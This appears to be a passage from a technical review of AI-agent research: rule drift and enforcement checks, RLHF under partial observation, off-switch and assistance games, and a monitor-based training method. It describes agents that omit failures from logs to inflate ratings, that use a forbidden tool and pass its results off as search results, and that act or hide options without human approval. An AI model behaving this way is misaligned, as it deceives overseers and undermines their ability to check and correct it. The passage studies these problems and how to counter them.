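When models took over a drifted queue from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and also mention run length and the models' own values as possible reasons. The inherited situation may also matter, because patients leave the queue as doctors see them, whereas an unwanted stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. The queue wasn't easier for every model, since Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted there under pressure even without a takeover,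 which they hadn't done in the fund.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that errors in a model's history make further errors more likely, and that reasoning before answering reduces this effect. In the fund, however, Claude and Gemini with reasoning often identified the right goal but still failed to reach it.

### Restating and enforcing rules

One remedy is to show the model less of its past. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asking a model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem, but the model worked reliably for longer when it saw only its most recent turns. However, each step of that task needed only recent information. In the backup example, a short window would remove the rule along with the unrelated conversation. Compressing transcripts carries the same risk.

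A developer could give a replacement trading agent the instructions and the current portfolio without the old agent's transcript. This would remove the bad example, but the new agent might still tend to keep the holdings it inherited. Menon and colleagues didn't test this. They recommend monitoring the transcripts that agents pass on and writing prompts that state every relevant constraint.

Restating the rule that applies to a request works well. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3.5-4B broke rules in 31.1 percent of runs with long histories and no restatement. A reminder in the prompt reduced this only to 28.0 percent. Their system extracts each rule when the user first states it, stores it outside the transcript, and adds it to later requests where it applies. This reduced the rate to 4.3 percent. Ding and colleagues also restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all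 models by inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens. But on tests of output format, an exchange that didn't mention the assistant's identity worked just as well, so the insertion may only reset the style of the conversation.

The model can still ignore a rule after a reminder, so Shen and colleagues added a check outside the model. Before each action, ordinary code compares the proposed action with the stored rules. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, the system can make the backup first or block the deletion. This works like the automaton for "never B after A", but it prevents violations instead of only recording them. With both the reminder and the check, Qwen3.5-4B broke rules in 1.9 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 broke none while completing 94.0 percent of tasks safely.

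The check can enforce only the rules that the system has extracted correctly, and every rule in the benchmark has the same simple form, requiring one action to come before another. GPT-5.5 had no failures in the 103 scenarios, but even if those were a random sample, its failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, applied outside checks to a robot arm that had to move objects without touching an obstacle. The prompt prohibited touching it, but with GPT-6 Astra in control, the robot avoided the obstacle in only 34.4 percent of runs. When software checked each route before the arm moved and made the model replan unsafe ones, this rose to 91.9 percent, and task success rose from 50.0 to 81.2 percent. The full system also helped the model plan routes and choose how to grip objects, so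 the gain doesn't come from enforcement alone. Xu and colleagues mainly blame poor planning for the collisions and didn't vary the length of the history. Their experiment therefore shows that outside checks can help, but not that the model had forgotten the rule.

These checks are easiest to build when a rule prohibits a specific action, such as deleting a file without a backup. An instruction to maximize profit doesn't prohibit any particular purchase. In the simulated fund, a program could compare each purchase with the accurate forecasts. A real fund has no such forecasts, and a bad purchase could result from drift or an honest mistake.

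## Evaluators who see only part of what an agent did

A check on an agent's actions works only if the checker can see those actions, and people who rate agents often can't. For example, a chatbot may read many web pages before it writes a short answer, and its user rates the answer without seeing the pages. The evaluator has to guess the part of the history that only the agent has.

Developers use ratings like these to train agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the run they prefer from each pair. An algorithm fits a return function to these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximize the learned return.

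### What training optimizes

Earlier theory of RLHF assumed that evaluators see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop this assumption. Let $\tau$ be a complete run, $G(\tau)$ its true return by the evaluator's own standards, and $O(\tau)$ the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$, which gives a probability to each run that might have happened, much as the robot in the corridor gives a probability to each cell. The believed return is the average over that belief:

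$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

The evaluator prefers run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This is the Boltzmann model of choice. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in believed return, so enough comparisons determine $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. But the standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw the whole of both runs, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return. Training therefore maximizes

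$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)] \quad \text{instead of} \quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)].$$

The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without first fitting a return function.

### A failure missing from the log

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can use ordinary logging or a setting that leaves no message when an installation fails.

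Suppose installing the driver is worth 1 and a successful second installation adds 10. A failed second installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the log omits the failure. When the log ends after the driver installation, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that the second installation failed without a message.

| Run | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
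| Second installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| Second installation fails, log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| Second installation fails, log omits it | −5 | −2 |

The evaluator ranks the worst run above the run whose log shows a failure. If the second installation succeeds half the time, an agent that reports failures has a return of 3.5, and the evaluator believes it is 3.5. An agent that omits failures has a true return of 3, but the evaluator believes it is 4.5, so training favours the agent that omits them.

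More suspicion helps, but the evaluator needs a lot of it. If the evaluator thinks a short log hides a failure with probability $q$, the return it expects from that log is $1 - 6q$, which falls below −4 only when $q$ exceeds 5/6.

Training makes the evaluator's guess of even odds wrong for this agent, though it could be correct for agents in general. The trained agent always attempts the second installation, so every short log now comes from a failure. An evaluator who knew this would assign −5 to each short log and correctly estimate the agent's return at 3. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ whenever the evaluator knows the environment and the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic.

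### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each run, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

$\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are their averages over the runs of policy $\pi$. The policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than a reference policy's, and overjustification if its $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. In overjustification, the agent gets a lower true return while making the evaluator underrate it less.

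Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$, and compare it with one that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the identity

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The first policy has the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, so the left-hand side is larger for it. Its $\bar E^+$ must therefore be higher or its $\bar E^-$ lower, and each possibility satisfies the remaining condition of one of the definitions.

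In the installation example, omitting failures raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The definition doesn't require intent. A policy that the evaluator overestimates can still be optimal, as in cases Lang and colleagues construct.

A very suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification instead. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a short log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which has a true return of 1, but the evaluator believes the return is −4.4. Attempting the second installation with ordinary logging has a true and believed return of −2.5, so training favours the attempt because the evaluator would see any failure. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting reporting last week's work and leaves no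 time to plan the next steps.

An evaluator who trusts silence too much can also teach an agent to do nothing. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can produce a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is 90 percent confident that silence means success, the agent gets most of the credit without attempting the installation. At only 10 percent confidence, training favours the long report.

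### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

A better algorithm could take the evaluator's beliefs into account. Even if it were given those beliefs exactly, it could infer only believed returns from the evaluator's choices. Two return functions with the same believed returns produce the same choices, so more comparisons would not distinguish them.

Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that turns true returns into believed returns, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each run. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the return function up to a constant exactly when

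$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}.$$

The kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ contains the changes in return that cancel out in the evaluator's averages. The image of $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the return functions that some reward on states can produce. A nonzero function in both is an error in the return that can't be detected with any amount of data.

The driver example has such an error. A success message looks the same under both logging settings, so we can infer only the average return of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, returns of 11 and 11 fit the choices perfectly, and so do 111 and −89. An algorithm that assigned 111 to success under the setting that omits failures would train the agent to use that setting.

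The example with silent success has no ambiguity, even though a silent log could mean that the agent stopped or that it succeeded. Stopping passes only through states whose rewards the algorithm can work out from other runs, up to a constant. The algorithm can then use the return of stopping and the evaluator's average to calculate the return of silent success. This works only because rewards depend on states. If the return could be any function of the history, some ambiguity would remain whenever two runs looked the same to the evaluator.

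Lang and colleagues used a simulated evaluator to test standard RLHF and an algorithm that was given the evaluator's beliefs in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other algorithm found it in three settings. Ambiguity remained in the setting where the second algorithm failed and in one where it succeeded. They attribute that success to luck.

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. Larger errors are a bigger problem, because people differ and rarely form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works with beliefs about features and shows that its guarantee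 needs an assumed model broad enough to cover the evaluator's real beliefs. Standard RLHF doesn't meet this condition, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$.

### When a human can stop the agent

The gap in information also matters when a human has to approve an action. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the Off-Switch Game, in which an assistant can act, switch itself off or wait for a human to decide. Both receive the same payoff: $u$ if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. A rational human who knows $u$ allows the action only when $u$ is positive. Waiting therefore has an expected payoff of

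$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\, 0),$$

where the right-hand side is the best that an assistant that doesn't know $u$ can do by deciding alone. The assistant never loses by deferring.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI assistant who each know something the other doesn't. In the paper's main example, the assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

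| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. The assistant does best by running legacy code immediately and waiting only with modern code, which gives $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$.

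The human makes the same choices under both plans, so the gain comes entirely from the legacy code. Running that code is worth 1 on average. If the assistant waits, the human approves the code only on version 2.0, where it fails. The human is rational but doesn't know which code they are approving.

If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human could decide correctly every time, for a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer to the human without reducing the payoff if it can communicate everything it observes, or if the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

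When communication is limited, allowing a little more of it can make the assistant defer less. The next table shows a rescaled version of the original example with 12 equally likely cases. The human sees the row and the assistant sees the column. One payoff is 1.5 instead of the original 1, because at 1 a plan that always defers does equally well.

| Human sees | Assistant sees X | Assistant sees Y | Assistant sees Z |
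|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't send any information, it should always wait. The human then approves only in row 4, for an average payoff of 2.50. If the assistant can send one bit, it should use the message to distinguish X from Y and act without asking in Z. This plan defers to the human in two thirds of cases and averages 3.29, compared with 3.25 for the best plan that always waits. With three possible messages, the assistant can report exactly what it sees, and always waiting is again optimal, with an average payoff of 3.46.

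Giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, the assistant always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of its two types of code without asking. This raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3 but halves deference.

These examples show that such cases can occur, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise naturally. The assistant in the model acts alone only when this serves the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may leave out things the human cares about, in which case maximizing it could be worse than deferring. The model also treats running a script without asking and disabling an off switch as the same action, so its results are better evidence about when asking permission is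 useful than about whether a trained agent would resist shutdown.

### Hiding information to help

The off-switch game is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a payoff but only the human knows their own preferences. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but gives the human strictly more information.

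Giving an assistant the same payoff as the human can remove its incentive to hide failures. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human should skip the experiment, for a payoff of 0. With a log, they run it only after a success, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, because the human's better decision raises the payoff they share. In Lang and colleagues' example, training instead rewards the agent for the evaluator's opinion of the run.

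But the assistant may have to hide something if it knows more than the human and can't share what it knows. In one example, a human chooses from a list of software versions without knowing which are compatible with their computer. The assistant knows, but it can only remove versions from the list, so its best plan is to remove the incompatible ones. Each removal interferes with observations by the definition above, yet a human who knows the assistant does this learns more from the shorter list than from the full one.

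Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. If the assistant can send free and unlimited messages, there is an optimal pair without any interfering action. They doubt that such messages would remove the problem in practice, because reading them takes effort and people may misunderstand them.

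These results assume that the human plays their part optimally. A human who picks the better option each time may not reveal the preferences the assistant needs to know. In another example, the assistant misrepresents the computers on offer so that the human's choice reveals which type they prefer. Neither side has to do this if the human can state the preference directly.

People who make mistakes create a further incentive. One of two commands is better, and it is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, while the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact value, and a summary says only which command is better. With the summary, the human sees a choice between 4 and 0. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the expected payoffs are

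$$\text{summary: } 4\,\sigma(4) = 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac12\big[\sigma(1) + 7\,\sigma(7)\big] = 3.86.$$

Emmons and colleagues explain that people are more likely to misread the longer manual, but their calculation doesn't use the manual's length. The summary does better because the Boltzmann model assumes that people choose the wrong command 27 percent of the time when the commands differ in value by only 1. The example therefore depends heavily on that model, and they haven't tested it with people.

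A simulated human chose among five products while the assistant could hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products reduced the payoff. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products, but hiding too many lost information that only the human had. When the human chose almost at random, the best plan was to hide all but one product, which made the choice for them.

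### From optimal policies to trained agents

Real evaluators don't follow the Boltzmann model exactly. Lang and colleagues consider it an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues consider how good an interaction is at the time, not its later effects on the user. Even a person who saw everything an assistant did could rate it wrongly by mispredicting those effects.

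The theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not find. Finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard in the partially observable off-switch game and harder still in general assistance games. A trained agent may miss an advantageous way to mislead its evaluator, or may mislead the evaluator in ways that an optimal agent wouldn't.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions with a search tool. The models could also use a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. When training rewarded only the outcome, use of the forbidden tool rose from under 1 percent of runs to nearly 100 percent for all three models. In 5 to 15 percent of runs, the models presented the forbidden tool's results as ordinary search results.

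Li and colleagues argue that evaluators' beliefs are hard to model for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model, the monitor, to read the full run and report deception. A fixed verifier checks each report, and confirmed reports reduce the agent's reward. The monitor continues to learn during training because agents often found ways around a fixed monitor. With this method, use of the forbidden tool fell to zero, and the agents answered 38 to 47 percent of questions correctly without it, compared with 16 to 33 percent before any training.

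Li and colleagues' other two tasks give weaker evidence that outcome-only training causes deception. In a shopping task, forbidden tool use per run fell in all three models. In a role-playing task, deception rose slightly in one model and fell in the other two, although it was already common before training. These results don't support the paper's claim that outcome-only training pushed deception to nearly 100 percent everywhere. The search task also tests a simpler problem than the one Lang and colleagues model, because the reward depends only on the outcome and not on anyone's beliefs about how the agent reached it.

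Li and colleagues prove that neither the agent nor the monitor gains from dishonesty if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors stay below a limit. That limit applies to the worst case over all possible runs and reports, but their experiments measured average error rates, so they don't confirm that the verifier stays below it. The method also needs a complete record of the run. If part of the agent's work leaves no record, the monitor has to guess what happened, as a human evaluator does.
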